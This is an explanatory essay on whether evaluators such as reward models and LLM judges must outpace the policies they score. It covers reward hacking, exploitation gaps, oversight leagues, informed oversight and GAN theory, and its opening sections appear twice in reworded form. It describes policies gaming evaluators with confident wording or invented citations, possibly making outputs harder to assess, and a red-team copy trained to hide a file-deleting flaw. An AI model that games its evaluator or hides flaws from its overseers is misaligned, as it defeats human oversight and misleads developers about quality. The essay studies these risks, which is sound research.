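# Must an evaluator stay ahead of the policy it scores? Capacity, retraining and exploitation

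## What do exploitation, co-adaptation and capacity mean here?

Developers usually train a language model first to predict text, and then to produce outputs that score well on an automatic measure of quality. The measure has to be automatic because the second stage produces far more outputs than people could read. The model being trained is the *policy*, and whatever assigns the scores is the *evaluator*. An evaluator may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer), a language model acting as a judge, a suite of tests that a program must pass, or a mixture of these. *True quality* is how well an output does what the designers want, as distinct from the score it receives.

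Because the score is imperfect, training against it tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is to retrain the evaluator periodically on the policy's latest outputs, so that it learns to mark down the exploits the policy has found. It is an open question whether the evaluator must be more capable than the policy for retraining to keep the damage bounded. The answer depends on which of several meanings "bounded" and "capable" have.

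Suppose a customer asks a chatbot which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11, and a language-model judge scores the answer. The chatbot might say "0.9 is greater than 0.11" or "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". If the judge scores the confident wrong answer higher, the confident wording is an *exploit*, a kind of output that raises the score without raising true quality.

The pair of answers comes from *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* by Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), who measured how often such wording works. They had a language model rewrite pairs of answers that people had already ranked, adding confidence to the worse answer and removing it from the better one. They then counted how many of each judge's originally correct verdicts flipped. The share ranged from 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model fine-tuned for judging. These are older models, and the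 test involved no training against the judges, so it shows that the exploit exists, but not that a policy would find it. A policy's *reachable exploits* are those it can actually find under a given amount of optimisation.

Confident wording has been documented as an exploit for longer. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) compared identical answers with different stated confidence levels, and the reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, whether the answer was good or bad. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that common grading schemes for exam-style tests reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty, so a policy can gain by sounding sure even when the evaluator checks its answers correctly.

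### One round of co-adaptation

*Co-adaptation* is the repeated cycle in which developers optimise the policy against the evaluator and then retrain the evaluator on the policy's new outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, point out that every repair to the evaluator also changes what the policy is training against. The version of the loop in Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), is a convenient model, with four steps to a round:

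1. The current policy produces outputs, typically two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. A *label source* marks which answer in each pair is better. This may be a group of people, a larger model, or anything else that can tell the evaluator which of its judgements were wrong.
3. The developers retrain the evaluator on these labels. Under the usual method, the difference between two scores has to predict the label: a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the label source prefers the higher-scoring answer.
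4. The developers optimise the policy against the retrained evaluator, which stays fixed while they do so.

Then the next round begins with fresh outputs from the new policy.

In the arithmetic case, suppose the chatbot has learned to write "undoubtedly". Its new outputs are full of confident errors, the label source marks them as worse, and the retrained judge stops rewarding the word. During the next optimisation step, the policy may get better at arithmetic. It may also drift into another exploit, such as citing an invented textbook on decimals. Zhou and colleagues include fake citations among their twelve biases, but the labels collected so far don't cover them. The evaluator's most recent training data therefore always comes from the previous round, while optimisation keeps moving the policy towards outputs that the evaluator has not seen.

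Developers also have to decide what to carry over from one round to the next. They can train the evaluator on all the labels collected so far or only on the newest, in which case it may lose its earlier corrections. They can also restart the policy from its original state each round or continue from where it stopped, which keeps the exploits it has learned.

*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting policy, then average over outputs drawn from the trained policy. Developers usually subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the score to discourage large moves. But, as Wang and colleagues note, it measures the size of a move, not its direction, so an exploit that requires only a small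 move, such as a flattering tone, can incur little penalty.

### The exploitation gap and three meanings of "bounded"

The *exploitation gap* is how far the policy's score has risen beyond its true quality since training began:

gap = (score now − score at the start) − (true quality now − true quality at the start)

All four quantities are averages over outputs. If the evaluator has changed since the start, the current evaluator must score both the old and new outputs. Otherwise the difference would mix a change in the policy with a change in the scoring. Nobody can observe true quality directly in most tasks, so experiments substitute the scores of a *gold evaluator*, which is larger or better informed.

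The subtraction makes sense only if score and quality are on the same scale. Wolf and colleagues rescale each scoring function to mean zero and variance one, so that two functions that differ only by a shift and a stretch count as the same. For the gap, it is sensible to set the scale once, using the starting policy's outputs. Rescaling on every round's outputs would reset the average to zero each time and erase any rise between rounds.

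Here is an invented example on such a scale. After some training the score has risen by 2.0 and true quality by 1.5, so the gap is 0.5, and the policy is still better than when it started. After more training the score is up 3.0 but quality is up only 1.0. The gap is now 2.0, and somewhere in between the policy entered *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls. An exploitation gap can therefore open well before overoptimisation begins. (Wang and colleagues define a related "proxy gap" for a single output, as true quality minus score. The exploitation gap has the opposite sign and counts only what has changed since the start.)

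A claim that retraining keeps exploitation "bounded" might mean that there is a *ceiling in each round*, a number that the gap never exceeds. The gap can still reach that ceiling in every round, so the total damage can grow without limit. With a ceiling of 0.1, for example, it can reach 10 after a hundred rounds.

It might instead mean a *total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds*. The total is the sum of the gaps from all rounds, counting a round as zero if quality rose more than the score. If the total grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after a hundred rounds and 100 after ten thousand, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Exploitation fades on average, but this guarantee still allows an occasional terrible round, provided such rounds become rare enough. It may also give little protection in the first few rounds, which could be all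 that a developer runs.

Both of these concern averages over outputs. A *ceiling on the worst single output* is a much stronger demand, because an average gap of 0.1 is compatible with one answer in a thousand scoring 100 points above its true quality while the other 999 are scored perfectly. Wolf and colleagues argue, more mildly, that comparing average scores misses disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which matter most to optimisation, so they also compare whole distributions of scores. Even that comparison doesn't limit the worst case. The average may be the right measure for a chatbot that occasionally muddles decimals, but it isn't for a policy whose single worst output could do serious harm.

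### Five things called capacity

"Capacity" can mean at least five different things, although the argument that the evaluator must stay ahead of the policy is easiest to state as though capacity were one quantity.

*Size*, the number of parameters, limits what an evaluator can represent. A network so simple that it can only count confident words cannot detect that 0.11 is smaller than 0.9, however many labels it is trained on. It has a *blind spot*, a difference in true quality that no setting of its parameters would let it detect. Beyond setting this limit, size is a poor guide to how well an evaluator judges. On the unaltered answer pairs in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, two judges of 7 billion parameters agreed with the human ranking 53.4% and 71.8% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. A judge of 13 billion parameters agreed 65.6% of the time.

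*General skill* is how well an evaluator judges across ordinary tasks. Skill and resistance to exploits tend to go together. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) examined eight judges on one dataset and measured how often each changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 32% for a small Qwen model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the stronger MiniMax models, and its correlation with accuracy across all eight judges was −0.957. The panel is very small, and the paper treats the result as an association, not a mechanism. Models with similar accuracy can still differ in resistance. Two of Zhou and colleagues' reward models, both with 8 billion parameters, were almost equally accurate on unaltered pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but across the biases tested, altered wording overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

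*Computation per judgement* is the amount of computation the evaluator uses on each output it scores. It increases when a judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or when several judges vote. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning with making judges less biased, citing three reasoning models that had 10.2% to 12.3% of their correct verdicts overturned. I would not rely on this comparison, because it does not hold the model fixed while varying the reasoning, and Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not name among the reasoning models, had a similar rate of 12.4%.

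## What do exploitation, co-adaptation and capacity mean here?

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text, then adjust it so that its outputs score well on some automatic measure of quality. The measure has to be automatic because the second stage produces far more outputs than people could read. The system in training is the *policy*, and whatever assigns the scores is the *evaluator*. An evaluator may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer), a language model acting as a judge, a suite of tests that a program must pass, or a mixture of these. *True quality* is how well an output does what the designers want, as distinct from its score.

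Because the score is imperfect, training against it tends to produce outputs that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. One remedy is to retrain the evaluator periodically on the policy's latest outputs, so that it learns to give new exploits lower scores. It is an open question whether the evaluator must be more capable than the policy for retraining to keep the damage bounded. Both "bounded" and "capable" have several meanings, and the answer depends on which ones are used.

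Suppose a language-model judge scores a chatbot's answers to simple arithmetic questions. A customer asks which is larger, 0.9 or 0.11. The chatbot could answer "0.9 is greater than 0.11" or "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9". If the judge scores the confident wrong answer higher, the confident wording is an *exploit*, a kind of output that raises the score without raising true quality.

The pair of answers comes from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, who measured how often such wording works. They had a language model rewrite pairs of answers that people had already ranked, making the worse answer sound more confident and the better one less confident. The share of each judge's originally correct verdicts that flipped ranged from 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 68.4% for Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a small model fine-tuned for judging. These are older models,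 and the test involved no training against the judges, so it shows that the exploit exists, but not that any policy would find it. A policy's *reachable exploits* are the ones it can find under a given amount of optimisation.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier found that reward models consistently scored the same answer higher when it came with a higher stated confidence level, whether the answer was good or bad. Exam-style tests have a related weakness, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, because common grading schemes reward a guess over an admission of uncertainty. Such a scheme can mark every answer correctly and still push training towards a policy that guesses when it is unsure.

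### One round of co-adaptation

*Co-adaptation* is the repeated cycle in which developers optimise the policy against the evaluator and then retrain the evaluator on the policy's new outputs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, point out that every repair to the evaluator also changes what the policy is training against. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), ran a loop that makes a convenient model, with four steps to a round:

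1. The current policy produces outputs, typically two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. A *label source* marks which answer in each pair is better. This may be a group of people, a larger model, or anything else that can tell the evaluator which of its judgements were wrong.
3. The developers retrain the evaluator on these labels. Under the usual method, the difference between two scores has to predict the label: a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the label source prefers the higher-scoring answer.
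4. The developers optimise the policy against the retrained evaluator, which stays fixed while they do so.

The next round begins with fresh outputs from the new policy.

In the arithmetic case, suppose the chatbot has picked up the habit of writing "undoubtedly" and its new outputs are full of confident errors. The label source marks these outputs as worse, and the retrained judge stops rewarding the word. In the next optimisation step, the chatbot may get better at arithmetic, but it may also develop another exploit that the labels don't yet cover, such as citing an invented textbook on decimals. The evaluator's newest training data therefore always comes from the previous round, while optimisation keeps moving the policy towards outputs that the evaluator wasn't trained on.

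Developers also have to decide what to carry over between rounds. They can add each round's labels to the old ones or train the evaluator on only the newest, which may undo its earlier correction. They can restart the policy from its original state each round or continue training it from where it stopped, which carries over the exploits it has learned.

*KL divergence* measures how far the trained policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained policy, of the logarithm of the factor by which training changed each output's probability. Developers usually subtract a multiple of it from the score to discourage large moves, but, as Wang and colleagues note, it measures the size of a move and not its direction, so the penalty may not prevent an exploit that requires only a small move, such as a flattering tone.

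### The exploitation gap and three meanings of "bounded"

The *exploitation gap* is how far the policy's score has risen beyond its true quality since training began:

gap = (score now − score at the start) − (true quality now − true quality at the start)

All four quantities are averages over outputs. If the evaluator has changed since the start, the current evaluator has to score both the old outputs and the new ones. Otherwise, the difference would mix a change in the policy with a change in the scoring. In most tasks nobody can observe true quality directly, so experiments use a larger or better-informed evaluator, called a *gold evaluator*, in its place.

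The subtraction makes sense only if score and quality are on the same scale. Wolf and colleagues rescale each scoring function to have mean zero and variance one, so that two functions that differ only by a shift and a stretch count as the same. For the gap, it is sensible to set the scale once, using the starting policy's outputs. Rescaling on each round's outputs would reset the average to zero every time and erase any rise.

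In an invented example on such a scale, some training raises the score by 2.0 and true quality by 1.5, so the gap is 0.5. After more training, the score is 3.0 above where it started, but true quality is only 1.0 above. The gap is now 2.0, and at some point between the two measurements the policy entered *overoptimisation*, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality falls. A gap can therefore open well before overoptimisation begins.

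A claim that retraining keeps exploitation "bounded" might mean that there is a *ceiling in each round*, a fixed number that the gap never exceeds. The gap can still reach that ceiling in every round, so the total has no limit. With a ceiling of 0.1, the total can reach 10 after a hundred rounds and 100 after a thousand.

It might instead mean a *total that grows more slowly than the number of rounds*. The total is the sum of the gaps from all rounds, counting a round as zero if quality rose more than the score. If the total grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after a hundred rounds and 100 after ten thousand, so average exploitation per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This guarantee still allows an occasional terrible round, provided such rounds become rare enough, and it may be weak for the first few rounds, which could be all that a developer runs.

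Both of these concern averages over outputs. A *ceiling on the worst single output* is a much stronger requirement, because the average gap can be 0.1 even when one answer in a thousand scores 100 points above its true quality and the other 999 are scored correctly. Wolf and colleagues make a milder version of this point. They argue that average scores hide disagreements among the highest-scoring outputs, which have a larger effect on optimisation, so they also compare whole distributions of scores. Even that comparison doesn't limit the worst case. The average may be the right measure for a chatbot that occasionally muddles decimals, but not for a policy whose single worst output could do serious harm.

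### Five things called capacity

"Capacity" can mean at least five different things, although the argument that the evaluator must stay ahead of the policy is easiest to state as if capacity were one quantity.

*Size*, the number of parameters, limits what an evaluator can represent. A network so simple that it can only count confident words cannot detect that 0.11 is smaller than 0.9, however many labels it is trained on. This is a *blind spot*, a difference in true quality that the evaluator would not detect under any setting of its parameters. Size is a poor guide to much else. On the unaltered answer pairs in the tests by Zhou and colleagues, two judges with 7 billion parameters agreed with the human ranking 53.4% and 71.8% of the time, and a judge with 13 billion agreed 65.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%.

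*General skill* is how well an evaluator judges across ordinary tasks, and it tends to go together with resistance to exploits. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how often eight judges changed their verdicts on one dataset when the two answers swapped places. The rate was 32% for a small Qwen model and between 11.7% and 14.7% for the stronger MiniMax models, and across the eight judges its correlation with accuracy was −0.957. That is a very small sample, and the paper treats the correlation as an association, not a mechanism. Equally accurate evaluators can also differ in resistance. Two of the reward models that Zhou and colleagues tested each have 8 billion parameters and were almost equally accurate on unaltered pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but the injected biases overturned 23.3% of one model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the other's.

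*Computation per judgement* is what the evaluator spends on each output it scores. A judge can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, or several judges can vote. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning with making judges less biased, since the three reasoning models they name had only 10.2% to 12.3% of their correct verdicts overturned. This evidence is thin because Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they do not name among the reasoning models, had 12.4% overturned, and because the comparison varies the model as well as the reasoning. Voting can add little when the votes are highly correlated. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, votes from copies of the same Qwen judge had an estimated correlation of 0.944 to 0.972, so an extra vote mostly repeated the earlier ones, including their mistakes.

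*Information* is what the evaluator has in front of it, such as a reference answer, test results or the policy's written reasoning. A checker that sees only the final answer gives a lucky guess and a sound derivation the same score, and making the checker larger does not help. Good information can also make up for a lack of size. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, gave judges a reference answer written by GPT-4o and measured their agreement with human preferences. The agreement of a 9-billion-parameter judge rose from 80.8% to 85.7%, level with the 85.6% of a 70-billion-parameter judge working without a reference. If the larger model were the policy and the smaller one its evaluator, the evaluator would be much smaller but better informed. Some of that advantage comes from GPT-4o's skill, which reaches the small judge through the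 reference. Information helps only if the evaluator uses it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped in references that contradicted what the judges had learned in training, and the judges often failed to follow them.

*Speed of adaptation* is how quickly fresh labels correct the evaluator. It depends on how many labels the evaluator needs to stop rewarding an exploit and how long the policy trains between corrections. In Wolf and colleagues' loop, the evaluator received new labels on 1,000 prompts per round and then stayed frozen for 6,000 steps of policy optimisation. A small evaluator corrected daily could adapt faster than a large one corrected yearly, even while being behind it in every other sense.

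### The label source is a separate component

None of these five describes the label source, which supplies the corrections but does not score the policy during optimisation. The label source can be much stronger than the evaluator. Wolf and colleagues used a policy of 410 million parameters and an evaluator of either 70 or 160 million. Their labels came from a gold evaluator of 7 billion parameters, about 17 times the size of the policy. We cannot infer from such a loop what a small evaluator could do without a large teacher.

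Developers could skip the retraining by using the stronger label source as the evaluator, but this usually costs too much. People, or a very large model, can label a sample of outputs each round, whereas optimisation requires a score for every output the policy tries.

An evaluator can also learn faults from the source of its labels. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements expressing certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. The human preference labels showed a similar bias against hedging, but no particular preference for certainty. More labels from the same annotators would teach an evaluator this bias more accurately, and a policy that never admits doubt would still score well.

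Without an outside source of labels, the evaluator and the policy can converge on shared shortcuts. Wang and colleagues call external human preference data a strict prerequisite for the loop, based on one system in which self-generated rewards often failed to produce a reliable evaluator. Their survey also describes an adversarial method that retrains the evaluator against the policy without new human labels at every step. The evaluator's size and skill are therefore separate questions from how often it needs outside labels and how much better than the evaluator the source of those labels must be.

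## Why might the evaluator have to stay ahead?

Retraining can correct an evaluator only in ways that its design allows, while the policy goes on searching for whatever the corrections missed. The argument that the evaluator must stay ahead of the policy builds on this in five steps:

1. An evaluator penalises only differences that it can register.
2. Optimisation moves the policy towards whatever the evaluator does not penalise.
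3. Retraining changes the evaluator only within what it can represent.
4. A more capable policy reaches more exploits.
5. An evaluator that falls behind the policy therefore stops constraining it.

Retraining the judge that can only count confident words can change how much it rewards "undoubtedly", but the judge still won't penalize wrong arithmetic, so the chatbot's training does nothing to remove those errors. A more capable chatbot could also write a plausible false proof, another error the judge couldn't detect.

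### What happens to quality that the evaluator doesn't cover

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a version of the first two steps. They adapt an economic model of an employee with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. Quality has several components, such as accuracy and honest sourcing, and the evaluator covers some of them but not all. The policy divides a fixed budget of effort among the components, with diminishing returns on each, and it behaves as if it gave them these weights:

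- covered component: λr + (1 − λ)w
- uncovered component: (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the designers value the component and r is how much the evaluator rewards it. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the score drives the policy's behaviour, as opposed to the designers' aims it has already absorbed. Wang and Huang prove that an uncovered component never receives more effort than the designers would choose, and usually receives less. Total true quality is lower than the same budget could have produced.

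Suppose, for illustration, that a policy divides its effort between two components, correct answers (covered) and honest sources (uncovered). The designers value them equally, w and r are both 1, and the quality of each component is the square root of the effort spent on it. The designers would split the effort evenly. With λ at 0.5, the policy spends 80% of its effort on correct answers and 20% on sources. With λ at 0.9, it spends 99% and 1%, and total true quality is 23% lower than with an even split.

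The proof assumes a fixed evaluator, but changing r in the example shows what retraining could do if the evaluator still didn't cover sources. With λ at 0.5, raising r from 1 to 2 makes things worse, leaving sources only 10% of the effort. Lowering r towards zero restores an even split, but only because the score then has almost no influence on the policy. This illustrates the third step of the argument, which theorems about limited discriminators (networks that learn to tell generated data from real data) make more precise.

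The model gives less support to the fourth step, that a more capable policy reaches more exploits. The obvious measure of capability here is the policy's effort budget. If the budget quadruples in the example, the policy still splits it between the components in the same proportions, and the quality of both doubles. A stronger policy facing the same incomplete evaluator therefore does better work, though still not as good as it could be.

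Wang and Huang do get a result like the fourth step when they measure capability by the number of tools a policy can use. Each tool adds a component of quality, which is whether the policy used it correctly, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create at least 55 components and 100 tools create at least 5,050. If the developers' budget covers five components per tool, the evaluator would cover at most 91% of the components for 10 tools and 10% for 100 tools. The result assumes that spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, which Wang and Huang argue is normally the case.

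It also depends on how one counts coverage. They argue that a single overall score covers just one component, however sophisticated the network that produces it. This seems mistaken, because their own measure of true quality is a single number, the weighted sum of all the components. An evaluator that computed this sum exactly would also output one number and would leave nothing to exploit. Coverage depends on which differences in quality change the score.

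Wang and Huang also conjecture that coverage shrinks as the policy improves, because more capable policies produce more complex outputs. They suggest that beyond some threshold, a policy would put effort into making its outputs harder to assess. If true, this would directly support the fourth step, but they say they have not proved it.

### Oversight leagues

An *oversight league* is a proposed training scheme that assumes the evaluator must stay ahead of the policy. The two train against each other, and the evaluator gets extra training to keep its lead. The proposal rests on five assumptions and is unusually explicit about what would follow if each one failed.

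Two assumptions explain why the scheme needs an artificial evaluator that keeps improving. The first is that nobody will write down human values exactly before very powerful AI arrives, so any evaluator will be an approximation. If somebody did, developers could aim at those values directly and discard the scheme. The second is that human overseers cannot improve at an arbitrary rate, so a sufficiently capable policy would eventually game them. If people could keep up with the help of AI tools, developers would again have a reason to drop the scheme.

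*Linear capability ordering* is the assumption that most directly supports the conclusion that the evaluator must stay ahead. Under this assumption, a policy above some capability threshold can game any fixed evaluator, and a policy that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game it. The proposal acknowledges that the ordering might fail. The evaluator could be better than the policy in some kinds of interaction and worse in others, and it would then be hard to ensure that the evaluator is ahead in all of them.

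A more basic problem is that the proposal defines an evaluator's capability as its ability to prevent gaming. An evaluator that the policy games is therefore behind by definition, which implies nothing about its size, general skill or computation per judgement. To learn whether a small evaluator can contain a large policy, we would need an independent measure of capability and evidence that it predicts gaming.

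The *point of no return* is the assumption that even a minor lead for the policy is catastrophic, because the policy can use it to gain a lasting advantage without the evaluator noticing. If this assumption is false, a trailing evaluator could catch up, or developers could return the policy to an earlier version. Restarting the policy from its original state is a standard option in the co-adaptation loop, so the assumption looks too strong for an ordinary training run with a reliable label source. It is more plausible when the policy can hide its exploits from the label source or do serious damage before anyone restarts it.

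The remaining assumption is that there is a narrow range in which the evaluator is ahead but the policy can still learn from it. An evaluator too far ahead might give every attempt the lowest score, which would make it hard to fool but wouldn't show the policy how to improve. The evidence offered for such a range is that generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, sometimes train successfully although the two are never perfectly matched. If no such range existed, the scheme might break down.

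The extra training for the evaluator is useful even without the five assumptions. Besides reusing outputs from past versions of the policy, developers can search for the input the evaluator scores highest, confirm that it is bad, and add it to the training data as a negative example. This search finds some exploits before the policy does, whereas the ordinary loop finds them one round late.

### Knowing what the policy knows

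The evaluator may also need to know more than the policy, so that the policy cannot predict its errors. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an encyclopedia-style article, describes a strong agent that rewards a weak one and wants it to do its best. From the weak agent's point of view, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising true quality if the reward is an efficient estimate, which means roughly that the weak agent cannot predict where the reward is too high or too low. According to the article, this is hard to achieve even when the overseer is smarter.

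Suppose the policy has to write an original story and plagiarizes most of it from an obscure novel. Copying takes little skill, but to detect it the evaluator would have to search an enormous number of books. Even a large lead in general skill is therefore not sufficient, because the evaluator may not know the novel.

*Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes that even a small chance of catching a forbidden action can deter it if the penalty is large. If copying gains the policy one point and a random search exposes it 1% of the time, a penalty above 100 points will make copying lower its score on average. But no penalty helps if the evaluator has no chance of detecting the copying.

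The evaluator could also give a low score to anything it doesn't understand. But this would penalize outputs that work well for reasons the evaluator cannot find, which may include some of the most useful ones. The rule is also hard to apply, because almost any action has some consequences that the evaluator understands and others that it doesn't.

*Informed oversight* considers letting the overseer see the agent's thought processes. In the plagiarism case, the evaluator could then look for signs of the novel in the policy's computations instead of searching a library. But the evaluator has to understand something about how the policy works before it can use what it sees.

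The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), tries to define what an overseer would have to know. A question-answering system is *ascription universal* if it is better informed than any computation it oversees, under every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to that computation. He defines "better informed" through the trust of some third party. Let E be our own expectations, E₁ the evaluator's and E₂ the policy's. The evaluator dominates the policy if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

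E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

If we knew what both the evaluator and the policy believe, we would still go by the evaluator's estimate. For example, if the evaluator estimates an output's quality at 3 and the policy's beliefs imply 7, we would expect about 3.

If we trust the evaluator's expectations even after learning what the policy believes, we can argue that training gives the right incentives. Suppose the score is the evaluator's expectation of true quality, and the policy chooses output A over output B because A scores higher. Then the evaluator expects A to be better, and because we trust its expectation, we do too. The argument assumes that the policy always chooses the higher-scoring output, and it covers only situations like those in training.

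Universality requires the evaluator to be ahead only of the computation it oversees, so the evaluator scales with that computation. Christiano notes that no fixed system could be ahead of every computation, because computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. He is mainly interested in evaluators only slightly more powerful than the computation they oversee. In his practical version, the evaluator can also use that computation as a hint. For example, the evaluator might be a debate between AI systems that share weights and activations with the policy throughout training. Much of its lead would then come from access to the policy's internals.

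A computation will sometimes fool the evaluator by luck, and training may find one that does because it searches through many computations. Christiano therefore requires the evaluator to dominate the whole training process, including the selection, and not just the final policy. This resolves the problem, but it can make the requirement much harder to meet, since a training run uses far more computation than the resulting policy uses on any one answer.

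### Ten exploits and four penalties

A toy case distinguishes what the evaluator needs from how large it is. Suppose there are ten possible exploits and the evaluator can hold four penalties at once. The policy has access to the current penalties and uses one exploit at a time. After each round, the label source identifies the exploit used, and the evaluator adds a penalty for it, dropping its oldest if it already has four.

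If the policy can reach only four of the ten exploits, it uses each of them once, and from the fifth round onwards it has none left. If it can reach five, which we can call A to E, the process never ends:

| Round | Exploit used | Penalties after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | D | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | E | B, C, D, E |
| 6 | A | C, D, E, A |
| 7 | B | D, E, A, B |

After a hundred rounds, the first policy has exploited the evaluator in four of them and the second in all hundred. The difference comes from one extra reachable exploit, and the number of parameters in either system doesn't enter into it. A huge policy that can reach four exploits is easier to contain than a tiny one that can reach five. (The result also depends on the policy knowing which penalties are in force, so an evaluator that chose them at random would need a separate analysis.)

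Some exploits may do more harm than others. Suppose exploits A to E open gaps of 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1 points. If the evaluator always drops its oldest penalty, the policy can cycle through all five, for an average gap of 4.2 points per round. If the evaluator can learn from the label source how much damage each exploit does, it can keep its penalties on A to D permanently and leave the policy with E, for a gap of 1 point per round. The total still grows without limit, reaching 100 points after a hundred rounds, but the gap in each round is a tenth of what A alone would cause, even though the evaluator has too few penalties to cover every exploit. A policy that could reach all ten exploits would do no better, provided the other five opened gaps no larger than E's.

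One penalty may also cover several exploits. Suppose A, B and C are invented textbooks, invented journal articles and invented court cases. An evaluator that can check whether a source exists needs only one penalty for all three, so it can cover the five exploits with three penalties. But a penalty that is too crude, such as one on all citations, would stop the invented ones and also punish honest sourcing. The outcome of the toy case depends on whether the evaluator's penalties can together cover the exploits that the policy can reach.

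### From representing the exploits to exceeding the policy

The first three steps of the argument establish that the evaluator must be able to represent the exploits it is supposed to prevent. If the policy can reach an exploit that the evaluator can't represent, retraining won't fix the problem. This requirement is important, but it doesn't involve comparing the evaluator with the policy.

The fourth step introduces the comparison by claiming that a more capable policy reaches more exploits, but this is too weak to show that the evaluator must be more capable than the policy. If a policy goes from two reachable exploits to three, an evaluator that penalizes those three and a fourth still contains it. To conclude that the evaluator must exceed the policy, we would need to know that reachable exploits multiply so fast that no evaluator of equal or lesser capacity could cover them. We would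 also need to say which kind of capacity we mean, because an evaluator with better information might cover the exploits a policy gains through greater skill.

A more capable policy also has more ways to raise its score by doing the task well. A chatbot that cannot compare decimals may have no way to raise its score except by sounding confident. One that can compare them can also give the right answer, and if the judge rewards correct answers at all, optimisation may favour that over the exploit. The number of exploits available to a policy therefore only imperfectly predicts how many it will use.

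The claim that an evaluator must match the policy is most convincing when producing the exploit takes the policy's full ability. Suppose a policy writes software with a security flaw so subtle that recognising it takes as much understanding as creating it. An evaluator that judged the code unaided would need to match the policy's understanding of security, at least on that program. But a much weaker evaluator can catch a citation of an invented textbook by looking the book up. Whether the evaluator has to match the policy depends on which kind of exploit is more common, and the argument's premises don't settle that.

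The last step overstates the result in any case. In the toy case, the evaluator with four penalties failed to contain a policy with five exploits, but it still prevented the most harmful ones. An evaluator that falls behind stops constraining the policy only if the first exploit it doesn't cover is about as bad as having no evaluator, or if something like the point of no return holds.

*Local adequacy* is a weaker requirement than staying ahead of every possible policy. An oversight process is locally adequate for a particular model in a particular setting if it can tell when the model's actions there would be harmful, at least when the model itself knows. For an evaluator in the co-adaptation loop, this means resisting exploitation by the current policy and by those that the next phase of optimisation could produce. Some researchers who favour this approach accept that a reward model will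 probably never withstand every conceivable attack, but they expect continued retraining alongside the policy to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's flaws too much.

Retraining the evaluator on the policy's past outputs doesn't guarantee that it will catch the next exploit, which the policy may not have produced yet. Developers can look for such exploits in advance by training a copy of the policy to do something they can recognise as bad while keeping its score high. If the policy writes code, for example, they might train the copy to hide a flaw that deletes a particular file on a protected server. If the copy succeeds, the developers have found a way to exploit the evaluator. If determined attempts keep failing, they have some evidence that this policy won't be able to exploit the evaluator in this setting, even if the policy is larger than the evaluator.

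## What is proved about evaluators that cannot register an exploit?

The clearest theorems about exploits that retraining cannot remove concern generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator network turns random numbers into outputs, such as images of faces, and a discriminator network gives each output a score between 0 and 1. Developers keep retraining the discriminator to score real examples high and generated ones low, while they train the generator to raise the scores of its outputs. The generator is a policy, the discriminator is its evaluator, and the real examples are the label source. Training often ends with the discriminator doing little better than guessing, and the theorems concern what can still be wrong with the generator at that point.

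### The distance that a class of discriminators induces

A discriminator's design fixes a class of scoring functions, one for each setting of its parameters, and retraining chooses among them. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, measure how different two distributions of outputs look to the whole class at once. In its simplest form, the measure is:

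distance = the largest value, over all parameter settings, of |average score of real outputs − average score of generated outputs|

This is the *discriminator-induced distance*. Because it uses the best setting, it describes an evaluator retrained perfectly against the current generator. If the distance is 0.02, no further retraining could make the two averages differ by more than 0.02. Adding functions to the class can only increase the distance. If the class contains every function whose score changes at a limited rate as the output changes, the distance becomes the *Wasserstein distance*, which is roughly how far the generated outputs would have to move, on average, to match the real ones. The Wasserstein distance is zero only if the generator reproduces the real distribution exactly.

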